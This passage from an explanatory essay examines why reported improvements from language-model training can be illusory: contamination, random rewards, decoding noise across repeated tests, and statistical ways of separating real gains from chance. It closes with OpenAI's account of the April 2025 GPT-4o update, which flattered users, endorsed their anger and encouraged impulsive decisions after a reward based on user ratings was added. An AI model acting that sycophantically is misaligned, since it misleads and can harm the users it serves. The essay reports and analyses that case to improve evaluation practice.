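Chen and colleagues object that a strong Llama-based model also improved, while a small Qwen model that may have been contaminated did not. The small model's failure to improve suggests that contamination is not enough to produce a gain. But they also report contamination in the two models that the Llama-based one was derived from, so contamination may still be necessary.

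The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. If this figure is in percentage points, like the others from the same research, it nearly equals the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one when the untrained one is given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training.

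No single explanation accounts for all the results, but a developer can use the finding without knowing the cause. The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including meaningless rewards as a control. If a proposed evaluation signal improves a model no more than random rewards do, the gain is not evidence that the signal works.

### Gains without any training

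A model that hasn't changed can also appear to improve when it is tested again. Xu and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems, each time taking one answer per problem by greedy decoding. On the second test, the model solved six problems it had failed before and failed nine it had solved. In theory, greedy decoding always gives the same answer, but in practice the result depends partly on how the server groups requests. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

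More attempts per problem don't remove the difficulty if the analysis focuses on rare successes. A common test for new abilities looks for problems that the trained model solved at least once and the original model never solved. In one comparison, the original model attempted each competition problem 128 times, then did the same again. In the second run it solved 7 of 25 problems that it had never solved in the first, an apparent gain of 28% without any training.

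Chance easily produces such gains. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128. Requiring two successes removed all seven apparent gains, but it doesn't rule out chance. Across 110 comparisons between tests of the same untrained model, an average of 5.8% of unsolved problems still passed the stricter rule. One majority-vote run had scored 4.8%, which is below that average.

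Xu and colleagues therefore combined eleven tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen after training. When applied to repeated tests of the untrained model, this method found no gains. Of 22 problems the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11, while self-training improved at most 2. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

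The method also showed that self-training caused real losses. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, STaR raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%. It gained 149 problems and lost 106, whereas chance typically produces 10 gains and 8 losses in an untrained model. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the losses. All these results come from one base model and three rounds of training, so they don't show what longer self-training would do.

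### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began rolling back the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes how this happened.

Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It released the new version because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

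The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Afterwards it promised to test for flattery before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when measured results look good.

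The evaluation signal in this case was misleading even though people supplied it. Part of the reward came from users, so this was not a closed loop in which a model trained on its own judgement. The trial with users was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up ratings, namely whether people liked the answers.
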